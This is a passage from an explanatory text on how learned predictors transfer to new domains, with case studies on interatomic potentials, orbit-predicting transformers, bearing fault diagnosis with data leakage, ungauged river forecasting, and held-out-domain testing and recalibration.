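Other users of learned predictors can copy that test. To find out whether the pump alarm will work at loads higher than any at plant A, the engineers can remove the highest loads from their records, refit the alarm, and test it on the removed records. They should also do a separate refit that keeps the highest loads but drops an equal number of ordinary records at random, to separate the effect of missing high loads from that of having less data. If the alarm fails on the highest loads at plant A, they have little reason to trust it at still higher ones. Success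 would be encouraging, but wear could still speed up beyond the tested range.

When the test fails, some common remedies for rare events won't help. Giving rare cases more weight in training works only if the training data contain some. Adding physical constraints may not be enough either. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference that pulls air inward roughly balances the forces that push it outward. Sun and colleagues found that this balance broke down near the centre of the forecast storms, but no more in networks trained without strong cyclones than in those trained on everything. The imbalance therefore doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms.

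A more promising approach is to simulate the missing conditions and add them to the training data. Physics-based models can generate storms stronger than any on record because their equations still apply at those intensities, but fitting these storms into realistic global weather is still an unsolved problem. In the meantime, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based models alongside the learned ones. The results for 2022 weaken the case for preferring physics-based forecasts of record heat, but not of cyclones stronger than any in the training data.

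## Check that the data cover the new configurations: models of atoms

Most learned weather models train on past weather. Researchers who model atoms have more choice of training data, because a quantum-mechanical calculation can supply the outcome for almost any arrangement of atoms. The physical laws that determine the outcome are also the same in every material, so if a model of atoms fails on a new material, the likely causes are a gap in its training data or a flaw in the rule it learned from them.

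### What the models predict

A machine-learned interatomic potential takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and predicts their total energy and the force on each atom. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny step, recalculates the forces, and repeats. This can show how a crystal melts or how an ion moves through a battery. The forces traditionally come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. DFT takes minutes or hours for a structure that a learned model handles in milliseconds.

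The force on an atom is the rate at which the total energy E falls as the atom's position r changes:

force = −∂E/∂r

If we picture energy as height in a landscape, the forces point downhill and stable structures lie at the bottoms of valleys. Chemists call this landscape the potential energy surface.

To fit a model, researchers run DFT on many structures and adjust the model until it reproduces the results. In *Benchmarking Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials on Elemental Systems*, Tahmasbi, Knüpfer and colleagues (2025) did this with 26,524 structures of pure elements, some squeezed to 75% of their normal volume. They minimized a weighted sum of the squared errors in energy and force. The weight on force was 100 throughout, while the weight on energy was 1 for the first three-quarters of training and 300 after that. Forces supply most of the data, since a structure of N atoms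 has one energy but 3N force components.

### Symmetries that designers build in

Rotating a molecule, shifting it, or swapping two atoms of the same element doesn't change its energy. Most designers build these symmetries into the model so that it doesn't have to learn them from examples. One way is to use only the distances between atoms as inputs, since rotation leaves distances unchanged. Equivariant models also use directions, and rotating their input rotates the predicted forces by the same angle. With either approach, each training structure covers all its rotated and shifted copies.

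The symmetries also rule out some errors. If shifting every atom by the same amount leaves the energy unchanged, the forces must add up to zero, so an isolated cluster can't set itself moving. Some models lack this guarantee because they predict forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy. *Surface Stability Modeling with Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Mehdizadeh and Schindler, 2025) cites a comparison in which simulations with such models drifted by more than 100 ångströms, dozens of times the distance between neighbouring atoms. Simulations with models that derived forces from an energy drifted about a million times less.

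The model has to rely on its training data, because built-in symmetry doesn't help, when a structure differs from every training structure by more than a rotation, a shift or a swap of identical atoms.

Conditional shift can occur even though the physics is constant, because different variants of DFT give somewhat different energies for the same atoms. A model trained on one variant can therefore look wrong when scored against another. To avoid this, Tahmasbi and colleagues scored most models against the variant each was trained on. Other researchers remove part of the difference by fitting a constant energy correction for each element.

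### Surface energies and the missing crystals

The cleavage energy of a crystal is the energy needed to split it along a plane, per unit of new surface. Mehdizadeh and Schindler tested 19 models on 36,718 slabs cut from metallic compounds. They calculated

cleavage energy = (E_slab − n · E_bulk) / 2A

where n is the number of crystal cells in the slab, E_bulk is the energy of one cell inside the crystal, and A is the area of each of the slab's two faces. None of the models had trained on these slabs.

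Each model's score is its R², which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared error to the squared error of always predicting the average. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. Every model trained only on OMat24, a set of about 100 million structures that includes many hot and distorted ones, scored above 0.88. A model trained on OC20, a set of catalyst surfaces with molecules attached, scored −2.562. Its typical error was 87 meV per square ångström, compared with 46 for always predicting the average. It identified the most stable surface for 16% of the materials, while a model with the same architecture trained on OMat24 did so for 85%.

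Mehdizadeh and Schindler hypothesize that the model trained on surfaces did so badly at surface energies because OC20 contains no bulk crystals, so the model gets E_bulk wrong. The subtraction then turns a modest error per atom into a large error in the cleavage energy. Suppose a slab has 40 atoms and two faces of 20 square ångströms each. If the model overestimates the energy by 50 meV per atom in both the slab and the crystal, the two errors of 2,000 meV cancel. If it does so only in the crystal, checking the slab energies would not reveal the error, but the cleavage energy would be 2,000/40 = 50 meV per square ångström too low, which is half the average value in the benchmark.

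The benchmark also compared models with the same architecture but different training sets. One model had a median error of 2.9% when trained on OMat24 and 14.7% when trained on MPtrj, a set of structures whose atoms are close to their resting positions. Mehdizadeh and Schindler attribute the lower error to the variety of OMat24, but OMat24 is also about 64 times larger than MPtrj, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of size. Too little data is an unlikely explanation for the failure of the OC20 model, because OC20 contains 265 million calculations.

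A broad training set can still have gaps. The model that most often identified the stable surface had an average error of 5.8%, but its error was about 80% on compounds containing bromine.

### Energy surfaces that are too soft

Models trained on structures near rest tend to underpredict forces and energies when atoms move further away. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (2024) took 1,000 compounds, sampled ten high-energy arrangements of each from simulations at 1,000 kelvin, and fitted a line to the predicted forces against the DFT forces. The slope would be 1 if the errors were purely random, but it was below 1 on every benchmark task. The models also underpredicted energies.

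A spring illustrates the consequences. With stiffness k, its energy at displacement x is ½kx² and its force is −kx. If a model learns a stiffness of 0.8k, its forces and energies are 20% too small. Vibration frequency is proportional to the square root of the stiffness, so it is about 11% too low. Energy barriers are also too low, so simulated atoms cross them too easily.

The usual explanation is that MPtrj has few examples of high-energy structures, because it records DFT calculations in which the computer moved atoms toward lower energy until they came to rest. *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (2024) supports this. Models trained only on OMat24 showed less softening in energies, forces and vibrations, and some of the softening returned after further training on structures near rest. But while a lack of high-energy examples explains why the models are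 inaccurate for such structures, it doesn't explain why they nearly always err in the same direction. *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the underlying physical reasons as still unknown.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Coverage is harder to judge when a new structure combines familiar parts in a new way. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) built five such tests from small organic molecules. The table gives results for MACE, a widely used equivariant model, trained from scratch on each task. The ratios compare its errors on the new molecules with its errors on unseen arrangements of the training molecules.

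| Training molecules | Test molecules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2 to 6 carbon atoms | Chains of 7 to 13 | Errors stay low |
| Mainly alcohols and aldehydes | Carboxylic acids, whose acid group combines features of both | Force errors over 10 times higher, energy errors over 100 times |
| Molecules with one acid group | Molecules with two | Force errors almost 10 times higher, energy errors about 1,000 times |
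| Molecules with two acid groups or two amine groups | Molecules with one of each | A smaller gap |
| Molecules with one acid group | Alcohols and aldehydes | Force errors rise sharply |

In the second test, the errors were concentrated on the acid group, while all six models examined atom by atom predicted the forces on the carbon chain well. The models mostly got the direction of the forces right but their strength wrong.

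Simple arithmetic may explain part of the pattern in the energy errors. Suppose a molecule's energy is the sum of contributions from its parts. In the third test, every training molecule has one plain end and one acid end, so the training energies determine only the sum of the two ends' contributions. Predicting the energy of a molecule with two acid ends requires the acid end's contribution alone. This resembles the earlier example in which one input was always twice the other. In the fourth test, the training molecules have either two plain ends or two acid ends, so the energy of a molecule with one of each is halfway between the energies of the two kinds.

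This can't be the whole explanation, because adding a constant to the energy of an acid group doesn't change any force, yet the force errors in the third test also rose almost tenfold. Some of the new combinations also create new chemistry, as Nourollah and colleagues acknowledge for the last test. An oxygen atom in an alcohol has different surroundings from one in an acid group, so a list of familiar parts overstates how much the training data cover.

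### From bulk crystal to nanowire

A single simulation can also move out of the training range as it runs. Microscope images show two grains of zirconium oxide separating until only a wire a few atoms thick connects them. Zanineli, Focassio and Schleder (2026), in *Cross-Geometry Transferability Assessment of Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, calculated reference energies and forces for the stages of this process and tested 26 pretrained models on them. The models were more accurate for bulk crystal than for most structures in which atoms have fewer neighbours. Force errors were largest in the thinning neck between the grains.

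They then fine-tuned two models, MACE and ORB, by continuing their training on zirconia structures. Fine-tuning on one shape often made predictions for the others worse. Fine-tuning on a mix of all the shapes reduced the differences between them. The table shows how far two derived properties were from their DFT values before and after fine-tuning.

| Property | MACE before | MACE after | ORB before | ORB after |
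|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface energy, average error | 16% | 3% | 66% | 6% |
| Vibration frequencies in bulk crystal, typical error (THz) | 0.79 | 1.65 | 0.54 | 3.07 |

Part of the gain on surfaces is interpolation, because the fine-tuning data included some of the same or similar surfaces. The predictions of vibrations got worse even though the average errors in energy and force fell. A user who fine-tunes a model should therefore check the quantity the simulation is meant to produce, as well as the errors that training minimized.

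Good benchmark results on metals may not carry over to oxides. ORB had a 66% error on an oxide, but in Mehdizadeh and Schindler's test, a version of the same model trained on OMat24 had an average error of only 8% on metal surfaces.

### What fine-tuning repairs

Softening is one of the easier faults to repair, because if a model underestimates all forces in a material by roughly the same factor, a few high-energy structures are enough to estimate that factor and correct for it. Errors on a new combination of parts are harder to repair. When Nourollah and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of MACE on alcohols and related molecules, errors on those molecules fell substantially, but errors on the acids hardly changed. The fine-tuned models also did not consistently beat models trained from scratch.

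How researchers collect the fine-tuning data also matters. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, adapted a version of MACE trained on solid crystals to a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and metal ions. In one approach, they ran five simulations with the original model, calculated DFT energies and forces for 50 snapshots, and fine-tuned once. In the other, they fine-tuned after each simulation and ran the next one with the updated model.

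Both approaches used the same simulated time and number of snapshots. On 22 separate test structures, the original model's energy error was 21.2 meV per atom. Fine-tuning once reduced it to 10.2, and fine-tuning in stages to 5.8. The staged approach had a lower energy error after 21 snapshots than the one-off approach had after 50, although their force errors were about the same. Wong and Yang argue that the original model's soft energy surface kept its simulations within a limited range of atomic arrangements, so they never produced the examples needed to correct it. Models fine-tuned only on snapshots from those simulations went on to simulate chemical reactions that don't occur.

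The test set is small and the study covers only one liquid, but the mechanism it describes could affect anyone who uses a predictor to choose its own new training cases.

### Whether uncertainty estimates give a warning

Users could tolerate gaps in the training data if the model flagged unfamiliar structures. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer, 2026) tested three ways of estimating a model's error from its internal representation of a structure. The first measures the distance to the nearest training structures. The second trains a small network to predict the size of the error. The third trains several versions of the final layer and measures how much they disagree.

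The researchers fitted these estimators on large sets of crystals, then measured the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error. This correlation is 1 if larger errors always get larger uncertainties and 0 if the two are unrelated. On familiar crystals, the correlation was about 0.2 to 0.26 for the distance method and 0.4 to 0.64 for the other two.

The unfamiliar cases came from seven datasets of molecules sticking to surfaces. On these, the correlation reached 0.76 at best but was sometimes negative, meaning that predictions with lower estimated uncertainty tended to have larger errors. Each method gave negative correlations on three or four of the seven datasets when it used the smaller crystal set and the model trained on it, but on only one when it used a larger set and a model trained on that. The remaining failures involved medium-sized organic molecules, which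 are especially unlike the crystals in the training data.

Calibration was even worse. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 0.5 (worst possible), miscalibration was at most about 0.1 on familiar crystals but averaged more than 0.35 for some estimators on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the estimators on the two hardest datasets made all the correlations positive and reduced miscalibration to below 0.1 in almost every case. But this required DFT results for similar systems, which the user would not have for a completely new problem. Until those results are available, a low uncertainty isn't enough reason to skip checking a structure, though a high one is still a reason to check it.

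### Predicting orbits without recovering the force

The models of atoms were trained directly on energies and forces. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model could learn about forces just by predicting motion. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and wrote the positions as sequences of discrete symbols, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol, using 109 million parameters and 10 million sequences. Its predictions of position had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

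Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet as

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on planets in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true values, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one of them, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. A comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly led to the correct law every time.

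The comparison is not entirely fair because the comparison model was given the masses. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the positions contain very little information about m₂, yet the force is proportional to m₂. This objection has less weight for our own solar system, where the 1% of true forces could show how strong the force is on each planet. The five formulas are also weaker evidence than they look. A formula search always returns something, so it may return a different formula for each sample of poor predictions even if the model used a single bad rule.

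Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the experiment's design. Writing positions as symbols hides that neighbouring values are close together in space, and the trained model had only partly recovered this. They therefore trained smaller transformers on numerical coordinates, using simpler orbits around one fixed sun. When a model received only the last two positions, they could read the force from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it received the last 100, the R² fell to about 0.9, but they could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly. Models that received more positions also predicted the orbit more accurately.

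So Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show that transformers in general can't represent forces. But the reply doesn't establish that the model with two positions learned Newton's law in a form it could use elsewhere. Over a short time step Δt,

acceleration ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

Any model that accurately predicts the next position from the last two has therefore almost calculated the acceleration. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the force inside their models instead of adapting the models to a new task. They only speculate about better performance outside the training data.

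Both studies show that accurate forecasts don't reveal which rule a model has learned. A rule that fits an ellipse and continues it works for every planet orbiting a single sun. It fails if a second star of similar mass joins the system, even though the law of gravity hasn't changed. A model can predict one kind of orbit without the causal knowledge it would need to be robust to many interventions. Researchers can build some of that knowledge into a model. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into it recovered the law of gravitation.

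### What a stable law supplies

When the same physical law holds everywhere, λ in the bound on target error can be small, but new structures may still differ from the training data, and fitting may not find the rule that works everywhere.

Because the law is known, users of models of atoms can also calculate outcomes in the target domain before they rely on the model. They can take structures from each stage of a planned simulation, run DFT on a few of them, and compare the results with the model's. The engineers at plant B have no equivalent calculation for bearing wear, so they have to get their evidence from pumps that have already run.

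## Test on whole domains the model has not seen

Suppose the engineers have pump records from five plants and want an alarm for a sixth. They can test how well the alarm transfers by fitting it on four plants and scoring it on the fifth. The score reflects every difference between the fifth plant and the other four, including any the engineers failed to list, so it also checks their earlier judgements about stable relationships and coverage.

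### How to hold out whole domains

The engineers first decide what will be new when the alarm is in use. If it will monitor the same pumps next year, they should hold out the latest year. If it will monitor new pumps at the same plant, they should hold out whole pumps. If it will move to a new plant, they should hold out whole plants. They must not use the held-out records in any part of the fitting, even to calculate the average used to scale the inputs.

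They also need to choose between candidate alarms without using data from the plant reserved for the final test. With five plants, they can do this as follows.

1. Set one plant aside for testing.
2. Fit each candidate on three of the other four plants and score it on the fourth. Do this four times, leaving out a different plant each time, and pick the candidate with the best average.
3. Refit that candidate on all four plants and score it once on the plant set aside in step 1.
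4. Repeat with each of the other plants as the test plant, which gives five scores.

To get the alarm for the sixth plant, they run step 2 on all five plants and fit the winner to all the records.

Skipping the separate choice in step 2 makes the scores too high. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good, but each one's measured accuracy varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest-scoring candidate will then appear about 5.6 points better than it is, on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued in their 2020 comparison that a method for new domains is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

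Medical statisticians call this kind of test internal-external cross-validation. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that held out each of five healthcare databases in turn. Combining models from the other four improved the ranking of patients in the held-out database, but calibration was still poor, so a held-out test should measure both ranking and calibration.

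### How leakage inflates a score

Many researchers pool all their records and split them at random. If each pump supplies 100 records, nearly every pump will have some in the training set and some in the test set. A predictor can then score well by learning to recognize individual pumps, which doesn't help with pumps it wasn't trained on. This is a form of leakage, in which a flaw in how data is collected, split or processed creates a link between inputs and outcomes that won't exist when the predictor is deployed.

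*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect with simulated bearings, half of them faulty. Each measurement includes three weak signs of a fault, which average 0 in healthy bearings and 1.5 in faulty ones, and a strong signal unique to each bearing. Every reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. For a new bearing, the best possible rule averages the three signs and reports a fault if the average exceeds 0.75. Averaging cuts the noise's standard deviation to 1/√3, or about 0.58, so the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations from each group's mean and the rule is right 90.3% of the time.

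Logistic regression scored above 90.3% on fresh measurements of the bearings it was trained on, which no rule can do on new bearings except by luck. It also appeared better than a small decision tree, but the tree was better on new bearings if the training data included at least four bearings. Leakage therefore inflated the score and led to the wrong choice of model.

### What a damaged bearing sounds like

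A rolling bearing has balls or rollers running between two rings. If the fixed outer ring has a pit, each ball strikes it in passing, and the number of impacts per second is

(n/2) · f · (1 − (d/D) · cos φ)

where n is the number of balls, f is the number of shaft turns per second, d is the diameter of a ball, D is the diameter of the circle on which the balls' centres travel, and φ is the angle at which the balls press on the rings. With eight balls, 25 turns per second, d/D = 0.24 and φ = 0, there are 76 impacts per second. For a pit in the inner ring the minus sign becomes a plus, which gives 124.

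Each impact makes the machine ring briefly at a much higher frequency. Engineers can trace the outline of this ringing, called the envelope, and calculate how strongly it varies at each rate, which gives the envelope spectrum. A peak at 76 times per second suggests a pit in the outer ring. The formula holds for any bearing of known geometry, so it's a good candidate for an invariant relationship. But the raw vibration signal also depends on how a particular bearing was made and mounted, and a neural network can learn those details instead.

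### Bearing tests with and without leakage

Researchers have tested most diagnostic methods on a few public data sets. The most popular comes from Case Western Reserve University, where researchers machined small pits into bearings and recorded them at four motor loads. Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* describes a more varied set, with 26 damaged and 6 healthy bearings. The set has 20 four-second recordings of each bearing under each of four operating conditions, for a total of 2,560 recordings from only 32 bearings.

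Results on the Case Western data are often nearly perfect. *Bearing fault diagnosis based on multi-scale spectral images and convolutional neural network* (2025) reports 99.99% accuracy at identifying the type and size of a fault, with examples of every class in both the training and test sets. But each combination of type and size in the Case Western data comes from a different bearing, so a network can identify the fault by recognizing the bearing. The data also contain only one healthy configuration, and *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that any way of dividing its recordings causes leakage.

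Vieira and colleagues cite an earlier review that found designs open to this kind of bias in 40 of 41 papers that used the Case Western data. They also examined 18 bearing papers from 2025. Eight split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition, which usually puts the same bearings in both the training and test sets, and one didn't describe its split. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores of 97% or more.

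Splitting by bearing lowers the scores, but it also leaves fewer bearings for training, which could explain the drop. Vieira and colleagues ruled this out by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test recordings. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over fault types.

| Test recordings | Paderborn, raw signal | Paderborn, envelope spectrum | Case Western, raw signal |
|---|---|---|---|
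| New bearings | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Training bearings in a new operating condition | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Training bearings, repeat recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | Not tested |
| Later parts of the training recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On new Paderborn bearings, the network that used the raw signal did little better than guessing. The one that used the envelope spectrum did much better, but its advantage almost disappeared in the leaky tests. The one that used the ordinary frequency spectrum scored highest under a new operating condition (0.92) but only 0.61 on new bearings.

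A split by operating condition tests whether an alarm can recognize a known damaged bearing at a new speed or load. But maintenance teams rarely need to know this, because they replace a bearing once they find the damage.

Leakage inflated the score less in a data set from the University of Ottawa. Testing on damaged bearings that were also used in training raised the AUROC for the raw signal only from 0.87 to 0.90. The data set includes recordings of each bearing when it was healthy and at two stages of damage, so a model can't tell whether a bearing is damaged just by recognizing it.

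Factory records may identify the sensor but not the bearing. Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out whole sensors in that case. Sensors also pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so holding out groups of nearby sensors or entire machines is safer.

### From artificial damage to real damage, and between machines

A plant with few failures could create training examples by damaging bearings on purpose. The Paderborn researchers tested this when they published their data in 2016. They trained algorithms on artificial damage and tested them on damage that had developed in accelerated wear tests. Their best method, a majority vote of seven algorithms, correctly identified the bearing's condition in 75% of the vibration recordings. It classified more than half of the outer-ring damage as inner-ring damage. It never classified a healthy bearing as damaged or a damaged one as healthy,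 but the test included only one healthy bearing.

An earlier study reported 98% accuracy when training and testing on different bearings with real damage, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce this. Their best network had an average AUROC of 0.80 over 100 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Catching 90% of outer-ring faults would have meant false alarms on about 60% of the recordings without such a fault.

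Diagnosing faults on a different machine is harder still. In *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on ten public data sets to tell healthy bearings from four types of fault. The model combines vibration signals with descriptions of the bearing and its operating conditions. Its accuracy was 99.4% with a random split, but averaged 40% when they held out each data set in turn, with a range of 20% to 63%.

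Zou and colleagues' results on the simpler task of telling whether there is any fault at all are weak evidence of transfer. Accuracy on held-out data sets ranged from 63% to 91% and averaged 73%. They conclude that the model has learned something general about healthy machines, but 71% of the recordings in their pooled test set came from faulty bearings, so a rule that always reported a fault would have done about as well on the pooled recordings.

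The researchers also gave the model a few labelled samples from the new machine. With five samples per fault in each of up to three operating conditions, accuracy on one data set rose from 20% to 96%. These samples came from the same data set as the test samples, and the same bearing could appear in both, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognizing individual bearings.

They also held out one operating condition at a time, and attributed the worst results to speeds and loads at the edge of the training range. On one data set, accuracy was 88% at 20 turns per second and 63% at 65. But it was only 57% at 40 turns per second, well inside the range, so extrapolation can't be the whole explanation.

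### Forecasting rivers that have no gauge

Hydrologists have had much more success with the same kind of test. Most rivers have no flow gauge, so forecasts for them rely on what a model has learned from other rivers. In 2019, Kratzert and co-authors divided 531 river basins in the United States into 12 groups, trained a network on 11 of them, and forecast daily flow in the twelfth, repeating this until every basin had been held out.

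They used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the weather day by day and carries an internal state forward. This memory suits rivers because today's flow depends on water stored earlier as snow or in the soil. The network also received fixed attributes of each basin, such as its slope, soil and vegetation. They scored the forecasts with Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as the R² used for models of atoms.

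The network had a median score of 0.69 in basins that had supplied no training data. It did better than a conventional model calibrated separately on years of flow records from each basin (0.64) and the US government's National Water Model (0.58).

Later researchers have kept the design. *Multi-Model Ensemble and Reservoir Computing for River Discharge Prediction in Ungauged Basins* (2025) trains the same network on gauged basins and runs it on ungauged ones, and credits the basin characteristics with capturing the similarities and differences between basins. In 2024, Nearing and colleagues extended the approach to thousands of gauges worldwide. In ungauged basins, their forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading global system's same-day estimates.

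A randomly held-out basin usually has gauged neighbours with similar weather and geology. This makes the test too easy for anyone who needs forecasts in a region with no gauges at all. Feng, Lawson and Shen (2020), in *Prediction in ungauged regions with sparse flow duration curves*, therefore held out whole regions of the United States. They used the Kling–Gupta efficiency,

1 − √[(r − 1)² + (α − 1)² + (β − 1)²]

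where r is the correlation between forecast and observed flow, α is the ratio of their standard deviations and β is the ratio of their averages. The median was 0.56, or 0.62 when the network also received flow duration curves, which show how often a river exceeds each level of flow. These figures aren't comparable with Kratzert's 0.69, because the two scales differ. If we count the correlation of a constant forecast as zero, always forecasting the average gives −0.41 on this scale and 0 on Kratzert's. Feng and colleagues warn that the basic network can occasionally fail catastrophically because some inputs are inaccurate. Averaging several networks with different sets of inputs made the forecasts more robust.

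A newer type of network can do worse than an older one. Akinrele, Halgren and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Transformer and LSTM Frameworks for Prediction in Ungauged Basins*, found that an LSTM estimated upstream flow better than a transformer. Their target data came from National Water Model simulations, so the result shows which network better reproduces that model's output and may not hold for real rivers.

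### Why variety and measured attributes help

The same rainfall produces a flood in a steep basin with thin soil and a slow rise in a flat, sandy one. Recording slope and soil helps for the same reason that recording the make of pump helped the alarm. But the network can learn the effect of soil only by comparing basins with different soils. Another decade of records from one basin covers more weather but the same soil, so the number of basins in the training data matters more than the number of days.

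The bearing data show the same pattern. This table gives the amount of training data in Vieira and colleagues' main experiments and the best AUROC they reached on new bearings. Each Ottawa bearing counts twice in the third column, once for each stage of damage.

| Data set | Training recordings | Damaged conditions in training | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 36 | 24 | 0.93 |
| Case Western | 72 | 12 | 0.85 |
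| Paderborn | 880 | 7 | 0.80 |

The set with the most recordings has the fewest damaged bearings and the lowest score. The sets differ in other ways too, so the researchers ran a more controlled test on the Ottawa data. They varied the number of training bearings from one to four per fault while keeping the number of training samples that the network processed about the same. The AUROC rose with the number of bearings.

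### What five plants can tell us about a sixth

Say the engineers finish their five rounds of testing and get accuracies of 90%, 88%, 91%, 72% and 89%. The average is 86%, but it would be a mistake to promise the sixth plant 86%. If accuracies vary between plants along a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for one more plant is

average ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of plants, s is the standard deviation of their accuracies, and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from so few plants. The differences from the average are 4, 2, 5, −14 and 3 points. Their squares add up to 250, so s = √(250/4), or about 7.9. For five plants t is 2.78, so the margin is 2.78 × 7.9 × 1.095, or about 24 points. The interval runs from 62% to the ceiling of 100%.

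A confidence interval for the average of all such plants is much narrower, at about 76% to 96%, but the manager of the sixth plant needs the wider interval. Collecting more records at the same five plants would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between plants.

Four close results and one low one don't look much like a bell curve. A rougher calculation works without assuming one. If the sixth plant is no different in kind from the other five, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth has about a one-in-six chance of falling below 72%, the lowest result so far. To reduce the chance of a new worst result to one in 20, the engineers would need results from 19 plants.

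Both calculations treat the sixth plant as a random draw from the same population as the others. If plant four scored 72% because it runs hot, and the sixth plant also runs hot, then 72% is a better guide than the average. The engineers should therefore report each plant's score and investigate why plant four scored low.

The interval formula also works for the bearing model that Zou and colleagues tested on ten held-out data sets. It predicts an accuracy between about 11% and 69% on an eleventh data set.

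### Whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Testing on new domains is expensive, but Miller and colleagues found in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) that the most accurate predictor in the source is often also the most accurate in the target. They plotted many image classifiers' accuracy in the source against their accuracy in the target. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. Accuracy usually fell in the new domain, but the models kept roughly the same order. Nastl and Hardt's results fit this pattern, since models with all the inputs were the most accurate in both domains.

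Miller and colleagues also found cases where the relationship was weak, including tissue images from a new hospital. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues later reported real data sets where higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of which models those studies compared.

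The ranking of predictors can reverse in a new domain, as it did for the two pump predictors when the new plant's sensor recorded only noise. The source data are the same whether or not the new sensor works, so we can't tell from them whether the ranking will hold.

Source accuracy also can't distinguish between candidates when they all score almost perfectly. On repeat recordings of the Paderborn training bearings, the raw signal and the envelope spectrum scored 0.99 and 1.00, but on new bearings they scored 0.54 and 0.77. Low source accuracy is usually a good reason to discard a candidate, but choosing among candidates with high source accuracy requires testing on held-out domains.

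### Special methods against plain training

Methods designed for unfamiliar domains had no consistent advantage over plain training in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison on images. A benchmark on the Paderborn bearings, which Zou and colleagues use for comparison, supports this finding. It tests plain training and seven such methods on operating conditions absent from training. The table shows some of the accuracies.

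| Method | Hardest condition | Middle condition | Easiest condition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 32% | 77% | 99% | 71% |
| DCORAL, the best of the seven | 39% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| DGNIS, the worst of the seven | 26% | 66% | 70% | 57% |
| Zou and colleagues' model | 65% | 89% | 94% | 83% |

The best special method beat plain training by one percentage point on average, while plain training's accuracy varied by 66 points between conditions. Zou and colleagues' model did much better, especially in the hardest condition. But it trained on nine other data sets and received the speed, load and bearing geometry as inputs, so its lead may come from more varied data and better measurements, as with the river models. The tests split the data by operating condition, and Paderborn recorded every bearing in all four conditions, so none of these figures measures how well a method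 works on new bearings.

The engineers can still try a special method by adding it as a candidate alongside plain training in step 2. They should default to plain training unless the special method clearly beats it on the plants left out.

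## Measure locally, then recalibrate or retrain

Holding out whole plants gives the engineers a rough idea of how the alarm will perform at a sixth. Once the sixth plant has recorded some failures, they can measure how well the alarm works there and correct it. A hospital that buys a risk score developed elsewhere can do the same with its own patients' outcomes. How much it can correct depends on how many outcomes it has collected, because more extensive corrections require estimating more parameters.

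### Five ways to update a predictor

The table lists the usual corrections, starting with the one that needs the least data.

| Step | What changes | What it can repair | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold | The score that triggers action | Too many or too few alarms | The forecasts and their ranking |
| Shift the intercept | One number, added to the log-odds of every forecast | Forecasts that are too high or too low overall | The ranking |
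| Rescale the slope | A second number, which multiplies the log-odds | Forecasts that are too extreme or too moderate | The ranking |
| Refit | The weight on every input | Inputs whose relationship to the outcome has changed | The choice of inputs and the definition of the outcome |
| Retrain | The inputs and the form of the rule as well | Missing inputs, or a rule of the wrong shape | Faults in how the hospital records the outcome |

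The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The second and third steps both use the formula

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

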